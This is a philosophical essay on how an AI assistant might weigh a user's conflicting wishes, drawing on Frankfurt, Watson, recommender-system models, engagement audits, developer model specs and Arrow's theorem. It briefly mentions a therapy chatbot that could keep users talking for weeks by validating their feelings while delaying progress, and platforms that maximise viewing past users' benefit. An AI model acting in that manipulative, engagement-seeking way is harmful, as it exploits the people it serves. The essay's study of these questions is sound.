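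A signal such as fatigue can count as a voice even though it doesn't come from an agent that can plan or bargain, because it carries information about Ana that her typing may leave out. Nurses use such information when they judge pain in people with advanced dementia from their breathing, faces and movements. Gabriel's point that preferences adapt to circumstances is a reason to look for it in people who can speak, too. Someone who has had little for a long time may stop wanting more, and someone who has been exhausted for years may no longer think to mention it.

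But a signal of this kind shows a person's state and doesn't determine what to do about it. Suppose Ana's watch shows that she has slept five hours a night this week and that her heart is racing at 11.30. Her brother would conclude that she needs sleep, and her friend that she needs the videos. Carruthers accepts that people have more direct access to their bodily feelings than to their decisions, so Ana may well know that she is tired and still, like the assistant, have to guess what she needs.

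Telling Ana about the signal can also change it. In 1967, Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed slides of snakes to people who feared them, while playing a sound they took for their own heartbeat. The sound sped up for slides that signaled an electric shock and stayed steady for the snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sound was not their heartbeat, though they did not report less fear. One old experiment is weak evidence of how strong the effect is. Still, an assistant that tells Ana "you seem stressed" adds to the evidence she uses to work out how she feels, and if it has misread her watch, it may make her more stressed.

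The assistant can reasonably use such signals to decide when to ask Ana something and what facts to mention. It can tell her how little she has slept this week, which she can check, and ask whether she still wants the app. It has much less justification for concluding that her body wants the block and enforcing it, since that would replace her instruction with an interpretation that her own friend disputes. Signs of an emergency, such as chest pain, are different because they call for help on almost any account of what a person wants. Ana should also know which signals the assistant reads and be able to turn them off, since otherwise other people could use them to overrule what she says.

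## Whether wants endorsed on reflection outrank other wants

Ana typed both requests, so the assistant can't choose between them by asking which one came from her, but it could ask which one she stands behind. Many people would say that the request at six deserves more weight because it reflects how she wants to live, while the one at 11.30 reflects only what she feels like doing. Anthropic uses a similar standard when it lets users rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. But philosophers have found it hard to explain why reflection should have this authority.

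### Wanting to be moved by a want

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsed wants in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He calls wanting to do something a first-order desire and wanting to have a desire a second-order desire. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel a craving for the drug so as to understand his patients, and still be determined never to take it. Frankfurt says someone has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. An endorsed preference is a want that a person backs in this way after thinking about it.

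Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When he gives in, he can sensibly say that he acted against his will, although the craving is his own. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which of them wins. He can be clever about getting the drug without ever asking whether he wants to want it. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely, even though the craving would have made him take it anyway.

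Ana could resemble any of these people. At 11.30 she might lift the block and despise herself for it, lift it without caring whether she should, or be glad to still have something in her day to look forward to. The assistant's records would look the same in all three cases. If she is like the unwilling addict, Frankfurt gives a reason to say that the block is what she really wants. If she is glad, she has conflicting second-order volitions, one at six in favour of the block and one at 11.30 in favour of lifting it. Frankfurt saw that second-order desires can conflict, and he thought that someone who could not resolve such a conflict would become a bystander to whichever desire was stronger.

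His subject was free will and responsibility, so his theory gives little guidance on what other people may do. The unwilling addict's friends aren't justified in locking him in a room just because abstaining would be truer to him. Ana's assistant has a better claim to hold her to the block, because she asked it to.

### Why one more want should settle anything

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objected that second-order volitions are only desires, so including them in a conflict adds more desires without showing why any of them should prevail. Ana could want her wish for sleep to prevail yet not care whether that second-order want prevails over her others. A third-order want would need a fourth-order one to support it, and so on.

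Frankfurt had expected this objection. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson thought this was either arbitrary, because it refuses to go any higher, or an admission that commitment matters and the order of the desire does not, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Frankfurt also conceded in a footnote that someone may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly. If Ana picked up her ideal of an early night from a magazine that afternoon, it would be odd for the assistant to defer to it merely because it was a want about wants.

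Watson instead distinguishes valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing even a little good in doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. When she judges that something is worth doing, she usually also wants her desire to do it to prevail. For Watson, this second-order volition is therefore a result of her judgement and not the source of the judgement's authority.

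Watson contrasts a man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work with a celibate who sees some good in sex and gives it up for something better. The assistant could usefully ask Ana whether she sees any good in the videos. If she sees none, the block takes away nothing she values. If she sees some, the assistant has a reason to look for a time when she can watch them without losing sleep.

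Watson also noticed that a desire can temporarily change what someone judges to be good. At 11.30 Ana may sincerely believe that relaxing matters more than sleep, but only while she wants the next episode. The assistant could test this by asking her at lunch on a Saturday. A want can also sound like a value without being one. Watson describes people whose upbringing makes them feel guilty at the thought of divorce, though they see no justification for staying married. If Ana's friend is right about her mother's rule, the request at six is a want like theirs, and Watson's distinction favours the videos.

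Giving priority to the wants a person endorses on reflection doesn't protect her from someone who has shaped her values. Watson wrote in 1982 that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly. He admitted that his own account had the same difficulty. A user whose productivity assistant had removed their interest in friends would be in the same position as those citizens.

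### Frankfurt's later answers

In the decades that followed, Frankfurt tried several times to say what ends the series of higher-order wants. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016) traces the changes. In 1988 Frankfurt compared the question to checking a sum. Someone could go on checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary if she has no doubt and expects further checks to agree. In 1992 he proposed that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no tendency to change her condition.

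Satisfaction stops the regress because it is the absence of restlessness, not another want. But it is a poor guide to whom the assistant should serve. Ana reverses herself every night, so it is doubtful that she is satisfied with either want. Someone else might be satisfied only because she is too worn out to want anything different. Frankfurt (2005) accepted in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* that people may consent to their desires "in weary resignation". According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, he also held that a person can identify with a desire without approving of it. Identifying with a desire may be enough to make it hers, but it doesn't show that she would be better off acting on it.

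In the 2004 lectures, Frankfurt also sets a harsh rule for the desires a person disowns. He denies that having a desire gives her any reason to satisfy it. She must decide whether to accept or disown it, and a desire she disowns gets no place in her priorities. His example is a father with a sudden urge to kill the son he loves. It would be absurd to say that the father has a weak reason to kill him, which his stronger reasons outweigh. The rule is plausible for that father but much less plausible for Ana, who may disown her wish for the videos at six because she feels ashamed of it.

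The philosopher David Velleman argued that disowning a desire can do damage. He used Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thought the patient's effort to cut himself off from the hatred made him ill more than the mixed feelings did. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, whereas someone can disown a desire and remain fully aware of it. The distinction is fair, but two years later Frankfurt himself described people pushing unacceptable desires away with "barriers of repression and inhibition", sometimes without knowing it. An assistant that helped Ana silence every want she was ashamed of could make her more divided.

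### Trusting the system that plans

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, suggested in 2012 that neuroscience might identify the wants that count. In a post called *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, he proposed that people may choose inconsistently because their Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed systems for valuing actions all contribute to their choices. If people would reject the outputs of the first two on reflection, an AI might only have to consider the goal-directed system, which looks more like something with a utility function. It could then extrapolate that system's values, working out what they would become if the person knew more and thought better.

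This was tentative, as the "Maybe" suggests, but it has some merit. Christopher Adams's heavily trained rats gained nothing by pressing for pellets that now disgusted them, and it would be a mistake to treat each press as a sign that they wanted pellets. Similarly, we don't have to count Ana's habitual reach for a missing phone as a preference.

But this is a reason to distrust habit as evidence when the person no longer cares about the result. It does not show that goals deserve weight because a planning system pursues them. Frankfurt's wanton addict plans well. So does Ana when she switches to her laptop to watch the videos, so Muehlhauser's rule would not exclude even the want it seems designed to exclude. And if she rings her brother every Sunday without thinking about it, the habit may express something she cares about more than most of her plans.

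A planning system also needs a source of values. Adams's less trained rats stopped pressing because of an acquired disgust, which planning did not produce. If an AI disregarded everything that came from hunger, fear, disgust and affection, the goal-directed system would have very few goals left.

Muehlhauser's argument depends on the claim that people would reject two of the systems on reflection, so it assumes that reflection has authority, which is what needs explaining. The remaining wants might fit a utility function, which would make them easier for an engineer to work with, but Ana has no reason to care about that.

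### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a boy from slaveholding Missouri who travels by raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who has never harmed Huck, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck can't bring himself to betray Jim and says the man is white. Afterwards he decides he was too weak to do the right thing. He also realises he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up, and resolves to stop troubling himself about right and wrong.

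In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) argues that when Huck protects Jim, who is escaping slavery, he acts on sympathy against a bad morality that he accepts. Bennett compares him with Heinrich Himmler, who told SS generals that mass murder was a terrible burden and praised them for bearing it. Himmler followed his principles over whatever sympathy he had. If considered principles always outrank feelings, Himmler's priorities were right and Huck's were wrong.

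An assistant on the raft that served the preferences Huck endorsed would have helped him hand Jim over. Such an assistant should refuse for Jim's sake, whatever Huck wants. This limits what the example proves, because a want can be morally better without being a better guide to what the person has reason to do for himself.

Nomy Arpaly tries to close that gap. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that Huck's time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a fellow human being, though he never puts it into words. His reluctance is then a response to the facts that matter, which his principles ignore. She also describes Emily, who believes she ought to finish a doctorate in chemistry but grows restless and unhappy, and leaves. Emily thinks she has been irrational, but her unhappiness was a response to good evidence that the programme didn't suit her. Arpaly thinks leaving was more rational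 than following her best judgement would have been. Emily is a better model for Ana than Huck is, because nobody else's rights are involved. An assistant that had held Emily to her plan would have served her badly.

Not everyone accepts this. Bennett himself thought that a person whose sympathy overrides his morality is acting irrationally, and *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) discusses that claim. James Montmarquet denied that Huck deserves praise, because Huck doesn't believe he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck against him. These disputes are mostly about how much credit Huck deserves. An assistant needs to know whether Huck's reluctance to turn Jim in was good evidence of what to do, and it can be good evidence even if he deserves no credit.

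A defender of endorsement can say that Huck Finn reflected badly because he was a child who had learned his morality from slaveholders. With better information, he probably would have endorsed his sympathy for Jim. But this defense gives authority to a reflection he never carried out, and someone has to decide which of his beliefs to correct first. Most of the respectable adults around him would have corrected his sympathy and left his morality alone.

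### When the considered want does the harm

In restrictive eating disorders such as anorexia nervosa, the want a person seems to endorse can be the dangerous one. She may plan what she eats, keep to the plan despite severe hunger, and defend it as discipline. In Frankfurt's terms she resembles the unwilling addict, with food in place of the drug. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed young women with anorexia in the early 2000s and found that some understood the medical risks and reasoned clearly, but cared more about being thin than about their health or even survival. Other patients regard the illness as an intruder, so people with anorexia don't always endorse it on reflection.

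A person with scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, may be so afraid of having sinned that she repeats a prayer for hours, worried that she said it wrongly. She may regard her wish to stop as laziness, even though it is the healthier of her two wants. An assistant that deferred to her considered view would remind her to start the prayer again.

Watson could say that these people's ideals come from fear or guilt and are not really values. But some patients explain their ideals calmly, and then somebody else has to judge whether they are deceiving themselves. That person can also mistake real values for self-deception. A hunger striker and a fasting monk also endorse going hungry, and an assistant that dismissed every endorsement that was bad for someone's health would override them too.

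A better question is what keeps the endorsement in place. Prolonged starvation changes how people think, and some patients give up the ideal of thinness once they have regained weight. A hunger striker's reasons are about something outside herself and would normally remain after a few good meals. This test can fail, because some patients keep the ideal after they recover physically, but it helps with Ana. If she moves her block from eleven to ten and then to nine, and is more ashamed each time she lifts it, the assistant shouldn't assume that she is getting clearer about what she wants.

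### The rational agent in the shell

Economists who advise on policy have to say what people really prefer when their choices are inconsistent. They commonly treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes each person contains a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they find no good psychological or philosophical basis for that assumption.

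Suppose we give Ana unlimited powers of reasoning and every relevant fact, but leave her feelings unchanged. At 11.30 she can calculate exactly how tired she will be the next day, and she may still want the videos. Wanting rest more at the end of the day than at the start of the evening is not an error in logic. An economist could also give her perfect self-control, but would first have to decide whether she should control her wish for videos or her obedience to her mother's rule.

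*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification against this criticism ("econ" is a nickname for the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks). It distinguishes reasoning well from having attitudes that fit together. Ana's purified preferences would be the ones she would have if her attitudes were coherent, and this doesn't require a hidden agent who has them already. That seems a good answer to the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't help the assistant choose, because Ana could become coherent by giving up either the bedtime or the videos.

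Infante and colleagues think that policy should make it easier for people to choose, rather than try to satisfy purified preferences. This suits a cafeteria or a pension scheme better than Ana's case. If she can lift the block whenever she likes, it helps her little at 11.30, and if she can't, she has lost a choice at 11.30 to have one at six.

### Counting only choices that do not conflict

One could also refuse to judge which of a person's choices are mistakes. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They show that under weak assumptions these rankings never form a cycle, and that of all the criteria that never overrule a choice, theirs ranks the most options.

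Suppose that Ana can have an early night, watch until 12.30, or watch until three in the morning. At six she chooses the early night, at 11.30 she chooses to watch until 12.30, and she never chooses to watch until three. The rule ranks the first two options above the third but doesn't rank them against each other. So if the app plays one episode after another, the assistant can stop it at 12.30 without favouring either of her choices. But the rule doesn't settle whether the assistant should lift the block.

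Even that modest result is fragile, because the assistant will have fewer rankings the longer it watches. If Ana has a 1% chance on any given night of choosing to stay up until three, the chance that the ranking survives a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%.

Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their rule leaves some options unranked, and they allow for refinements. One natural refinement would discard choices made in conditions likely to produce mistakes. Ana's brother would discard the ones she makes at 11.30, when she is tired and the app is in front of her, while her friend would discard the ones she makes at six, when she is ashamed.

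The assistant can do more by adding an option than by ranking the existing ones. If it offers her an hour of videos at nine, with a block from eleven, and she accepts every time, that option ranks above both an early night and watching until 12.30 under the rule. This overrules none of her choices, but only because the offer has expired by 11.30 and she can no longer turn it down.

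## Software that learns from impulsive use and from considered wishes

Ana talked to her assistant at six as well as at 11.30, but the video app has little information about her besides her viewing record. Companies usually rank content by signals such as likes, comments and playing time. If she watches five videos in a row at midnight, the ranking software counts it as a success and offers more of the same.

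### A platform that means well

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled a platform that aims only to make its users happy but fails. They left out profit to show how much harm a platform can do just by misunderstanding its users. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who emptied it was hoping he would take it away.

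In this model, the user has a planning self and an acting self, much like Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doers. The planning self decides whether to open the platform. After each item, the acting self wants another with probability p, in which case the user continues without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the planning self decides whether to continue.

Each item is worth v on average to the planning self until it has had enough. After every item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. Once the planning self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it and still cost W. This gives two formulas:

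Expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user is glad to have seen, and the second covers the items she watches after those. If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the platform.

Suppose for Ana v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.75, so she wants four videos on an average visit. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to stop watching but otherwise stay the same.

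| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises, Ana watches more and benefits less, until at 0.9 a visit would leave her worse off and she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the value that maximises viewing always leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. If the platform raised p any further, its most devoted users would suddenly quit.

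Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If p is 0 and q rises to 6/7, Ana again watches seven videos on average, but now the visit is worth 7 to her instead of 1. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't distinguish them by that alone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in working on the user's behalf would have the same difficulty if it saw only her activity. Ana's assistant would too if it had only her phone records.

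A video that is hard to stop watching can still be good for the viewer, because the most gripping videos may also be the best. Suppose each video is worth 2 + p to Ana, where p measures how hard it is to stop watching. Her benefit rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero when p reaches about 0.88 and she is watching between 11 and 12 videos. A platform that maximised viewing would pass the point where she benefits most, and its data would not show that it had.

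In the model, the assistant has another option besides keeping or lifting the block. Kleinberg and colleagues treat autoplay and enforced breaks as features that change how the two selves share control. If p is 0.75 and the assistant pauses the app after every video, the planning self decides each time whether to continue. In the ideal case, Ana watches four videos and gets a benefit of 4. Without the pauses, she would watch seven and get a benefit of 1.

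Some of the model's assumptions are for convenience. The videos are independent draws from an unchanging supply, and Ana can estimate correctly what a visit will be worth. The model also leaves out how past use of something addictive changes how much a person needs it. But Kleinberg and colleagues also stipulate that the planning self's preferences are the person's actual ones, a normative assumption that Ana's friend would reject.

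In the model, opening the app is the planning self's decision, so Ana's request at 11.30 counts as considered and as evidence that she expects to benefit. The model can explain why she is still watching at two in the morning, but not why someone who set a block at six would regret asking for the app at all.

### Training an algorithm by refusing it

Ana might also try to change what the app offers her. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. The software recommends one item at a time. The planning self accepts or declines the item, and if the planning self accepts, the acting self determines how long the user watches. The software tries to maximize viewing time and uses each acceptance or refusal to update its guess about what type of user it is serving.

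Suppose thrillers hold Ana for 40 minutes on average and are worth 4 to her, while nature films hold her for 20 minutes and are worth 5. Most other users really do prefer thrillers, so the app starts by offering her one. If she declines, she loses 4. But people who prefer thrillers never decline them, so her refusal gives her away, and from then on the app offers nature films, each worth 1 more to her than a thriller. She makes up her loss after four more recommendations. Counting the one she declined, she has to look more than five recommendations ahead. The general condition is:

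Horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here r(b) is the value of the better item to her, and r(a) is the value of the tempting one. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight she gives to the next recommendation relative to the current one. If nature films were worth only 4.1 to her, she would have to look more than 41 recommendations ahead.

Shirali models this as a Stackelberg game, in which the users commit to a strategy first and the software then responds as well as it can. By Theorem 4.1, the software's best response is to give each type of user a score, weight the scores by how likely each type is, and recommend the tempting item if the total is zero or more. A type's score is positive if that type yields more viewing time on the tempting item.

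By Theorem 5.1, when the software makes the first recommendation, Ana can steer it from the start if her type is common enough, because it already allows for such users turning thrillers down. If her type is too rare for that, she declines every thriller when her horizon is above the threshold and accepts every one when it is below. A far-sighted user therefore loses a fixed amount however long she uses the app, while a short-sighted one loses 1 on every recommendation.

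A button for marking items as unwanted can make it easier for Ana to reveal her type. Suppose pressing it takes 0.5 in effort and the software can see when she does. She no longer has to decline everything, but she still has to turn down at least half of the thrillers, because they hold her attention for twice as long as nature films. If she accepted more than half, the software would gain viewing time by offering thrillers even if it knew her tastes perfectly. With the button, her first recommendation is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 to her instead of 4. She recovers the 2.5 she gave up after two and a half more recommendations, so the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5.

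Theorem 6.2 covers this case and requires a small enough cost, here below 2. With the button, Ana needs less patience, but the software's purpose stays the same. An app that maximised her benefit would only need to learn which films she prefers.

The results also assume that users always accept the item they find most rewarding, and that they decline or mark an item only if they decline it often enough to discourage the software from offering it. Users must know what each item is worth to them, and the software must know how every type behaves. The theorems cover two kinds of item and assume that a user's interests stay fixed within a session. Shirali allows the same person to be a different type on another occasion, such as someone who wants calm music while working and a favourite singer in the evening. That is sensible for music, but it doesn't address Ana's problem, because at six she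 already has a view about what she should do at 11.30.

The theorems also assume that the planning self makes every decision to refuse. Ana would have to turn down thrillers late at night, when her planning self has the least influence. Shirali's examples include a therapy chatbot that could keep someone talking for weeks by validating their feelings while delaying progress. People may not decide calmly whether to keep using such a chatbot, either.

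### Evidence from real feeds

Theory can't show how often viewing time fails to match benefit. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied this on Twitter in a preregistered audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed, using people's own judgements of the posts. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected for them.

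Milli and colleagues then explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This ranking contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it potentially reinforced views the users already held. Asking people what they want thus also has a slant, as one would expect if the verbal self prefers agreeable company. The audit is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want from political posts. It is weaker evidence about Ana, who might well rate her midnight thrillers highly.

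Other experiments have changed people's use of social media directly. Kleinberg and colleagues cite trials in which people who stayed off it did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), a randomised experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, letting people set limits on their future screen time substantially reduced their use. They estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. The drop in use suggests that many people want what Ana wants at six. The 31% estimate is less certain, because it comes from an economic model that counts some of what people do in the moment as a failure of self-control, and so assumes her brother's view.

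Some evidence also suggests that users try to train their feeds. Shirali cites work by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues, which found that people engage in ways that exaggerate how they differ from other users. If so, people choose what to watch partly to influence what the software recommends, and a platform that treats their viewing history only as a record of enjoyment will misjudge some of its most deliberate users.

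### A request about a later request

Ana's request at six was an attempt to bind herself, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. He told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release, but Ana didn't say what the assistant should do if she changed her mind. "Block the app after eleven" could also mean that she wanted either a barrier or a reminder.

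The assistant would be justified in obeying the earlier request and refusing her if she had told it to refuse, knew from experience what 11.30 is like, and had learned nothing relevant since. The refusal should also be only a small burden on her and end soon, and she should be able to override it in an emergency. The most important condition is that she told it to refuse, because otherwise the assistant would be enforcing her brother's theory instead of her own decision.

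The case for obeying the later request is simpler. The phone is hers, and she knows everything she knew at six, plus how her evening went. If obeying is a mistake, she loses an hour or two of sleep. But an assistant that always gives way can't help her keep to an earlier decision, and people can legitimately want that help. A developer who made it always give way in the name of users' freedom would be denying them that option.

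The assistant could instead ask her beforehand: "If you want this lifted tonight, should I lift it, make you wait ten minutes, or refuse until morning?" She would then make the decision, rather than the company or someone with a theory about the parts of her. But at six she may give the answer her mother would want, so it would be better to ask on a quiet Saturday, with her record of the past month in front of her, and to include an hour of videos at nine among the options.

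She should be able to change the rule whenever she likes, with the change taking effect the next day. Waiting a day barely matters to someone who has reconsidered her bedtime, but it defeats the purpose for someone who only wants the next episode. The delay therefore serves some of the same purpose as Shirali's button, without relying on the assumption that only the planning self can press the button.

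Her friend would object that Ana's shame doesn't go away on Saturdays. A delay can't fix that, but an expiry date might help. If the rule lapses every month unless she renews it, she has to choose it again after living with it, which gives her a regular chance to notice if she no longer believes in it.

If the assistant never asked, it should probably lift the block tonight, remind her once of what she said at six, and raise the question the next day. She hasn't authorised it to refuse, and waiting a day to find out whether she wants it to would do little harm.

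### What developers have committed themselves to

The companies that make general assistants say they don't want to copy the video app. Anthropic writes in its constitution that products built to capture attention can fail people's long-term interests, and it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to for real value and not from compulsion. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its Model Spec commits it to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A company can't keep this promise just by measuring time, because seven videos were worth 7 to Ana in one version of the example and 1 in the other.

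Both companies also protect immediate wishes. The February edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts as many instructions as possible at a level that users can override through context alone, partly to avoid paternalism. In Anthropic's example of respecting autonomy, someone wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns but should try to do it their way. By analogy, Claude would mention Ana's bedtime and then unblock the app.

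Ana would get a different answer if somebody else had written the rule. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. Anthropic similarly lets companies that build on Claude restrict what their users can change, provided there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. Suppose Ana installs a focus app whose developer has told the model never to lift a block before morning. The model has good grounds to refuse her at 11.30 under either company's rules.

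If a user gives a general assistant the same order that a company builds into its product, that order doesn't outrank her later instructions. She can therefore bind herself more firmly by choosing a company's product than by saying what she wants. Developers could fix this by letting users store an instruction that outranks their later messages until a time they choose.

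## Voting among the parts and Arrow's theorem

If no single part of Ana clearly has the authority to speak for her, the assistant could let all of them vote. A vote between keeping and lifting the block always produces a winner or a tie. Voting becomes much harder with three options.

Suppose that on a free Saturday evening Ana could study for an exam, see a friend or rest, and that she asks the assistant to choose. Three parts of her have a view, and the assistant has somehow got their rankings right:

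- Ambition: study > friend > rest
- Attachment: friend > rest > study
- Fatigue: rest > study > friend

Ambition and fatigue rank studying above the friend, so studying beats the friend by two votes to one. Ambition and attachment rank the friend above resting, so the friend beats resting. Attachment and fatigue rank resting above studying, so resting beats studying. Every option loses to another, although each part's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

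If the assistant has Ana's parts vote on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Starting with study against friend leads to rest, and starting with friend against rest leads to study. Whoever sets the order therefore decides how Ana spends her evening. If her parts vote again whenever she settles on something, she switches from resting to seeing her friend, then to studying, then back to resting. If each switch takes ten minutes, she loses half an hour.

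### Cycles in people's choices

The mathematician Kenneth May looked for such cycles in individuals. In his experiment for *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), 62 college students chose between three imaginary marriage partners, seeing two at a time on separate occasions. The first was the most intelligent and the least beautiful, with middling wealth. The second was the most beautiful and the poorest, with middling intelligence. The third was the richest and the least intelligent, with middling beauty. Students could not say they were indifferent.

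Seventeen of the 62 students (27%) chose in a circle, preferring the first partner to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Each choice favours the partner who is better on two of the three qualities, and May concluded that these students had in effect taken a majority vote among the qualities. Careless answers can also produce circles, but about half of those should run the other way, and all 17 ran the same way. The other 45 students had consistent rankings, so most students did something other than count qualities. May designed the partners to produce circles, so the 27% figure doesn't show how common circles are in ordinary life.

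Sceptics have argued that much of the later evidence for circular preferences is ambiguous, because people choose differently on different occasions. If Ana had ambition's ranking on Monday, attachment's on Tuesday and fatigue's on Wednesday, her choices over the three days would form a cycle even though her ranking was consistent each day. In *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018), Butler and Pogrebna took such explanations into account and still found that cycles could be the most common pattern for specially designed pairs of lotteries.

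Their design draws on the fact that lotteries can beat one another in a circle. Suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9, a second pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7, with equal chances. The first pays more than the second five times in nine, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first just as often. Someone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will choose in a circle while following a single rule. So even a real cycle in Ana's choices would not show that parts of her were voting.

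### Arrow's conditions for parts

Majority voting is only one aggregation rule, and another might avoid the cycle. Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved in 1951 that every rule based on rankings alone has some serious fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version of his conditions, which we can restate for parts:

| Condition | For voters | For Ana's parts |
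|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings the voters have | The rule works whatever rankings her parts have |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Ana gets one consistent ranking of her options |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group | If every part would rather rest than study, so would Ana |
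| Non-dictatorship | No voter's preferences always become the group's | No part's preferences always become Ana's |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two | Ana's ranking of study and friend depends only on how her parts rank those two |

Arrow's theorem states that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Majority voting satisfies every condition except social ordering. Arrow's independence condition has the same name as the one that Luce and Raiffa's diner broke, but the diner's condition is about one person's choices from different menus, while Arrow's is about the results a rule gives for different sets of rankings.

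A rule that gives points for position breaks Arrow's independence condition. If each part gives three points to its favourite, two to the next and one to the last, all three of Ana's options get six points. Suppose ambition then comes to value rest more than seeing her friend. Study still has six points, the friend drops to five, and rest rises to seven. Ana now prefers studying to seeing her friend, although no part has changed how it ranks those two.

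In elections, voters can exploit the Borda count by insincerely ranking a rival last. Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied to this objection that he meant the rule for honest people. The objection is weaker inside a person, since a signal of tiredness can hardly be insincere, though a part that plans could in principle misreport its ranking.

Economists often assume that a theory of rational choice is much less problematic for one person than for a group. Kavka's *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991) questioned that assumption. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause had already applied Arrow's theorem to a single decision-maker in a 1986 chapter named after Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. If Ana has no common scale for weighing ambition against attachment, she is in much the same position as a committee. But Arrow defended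 his conditions with reasons that concerned citizens, and some of those reasons don't apply to the parts of a person.

### Whether the parts could have any ranking

Arrow wanted a rule that people could adopt before they knew one another's tastes, so it had to work for any rankings they might have. With three parts ranking three options and ties allowed, there are 13³, or 2,197, possible combinations of rankings. Many of these make no sense for Ana. Fatigue is unlikely to rank studying first and resting last, and we might not call it fatigue if it did.

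The philosopher Susan Hurley made a related argument in 1985 about a person who weighs conflicting reasons. Values depend on (or "supervene on") the facts, so two evenings that are alike in every other way can't differ in how restful they are. A value such as restfulness therefore can't rank a fixed set of options in every possible order, which the unrestricted domain condition requires.

Some versions of the theorem need only a single set of rankings but require the rule to treat any two pairs of options alike if the same parts support them. If studying beats seeing a friend because ambition and fatigue outvote attachment, then studying must also beat visiting the friend in hospital whenever the votes are the same. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, studied how someone might combine several identities into one preference. In a later version of the paper, Binder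 notes that Hurley raised a similar objection to these versions of the theorem.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, shows that few sets of rankings may be possible when the "voters" are fixed criteria. In his model, scientists rank seven theories by simplicity and by fit with the data. An unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion pairs of rankings, but at most 511 can occur, because the simplicity ranking never changes and there are only 511 possible sets of data.

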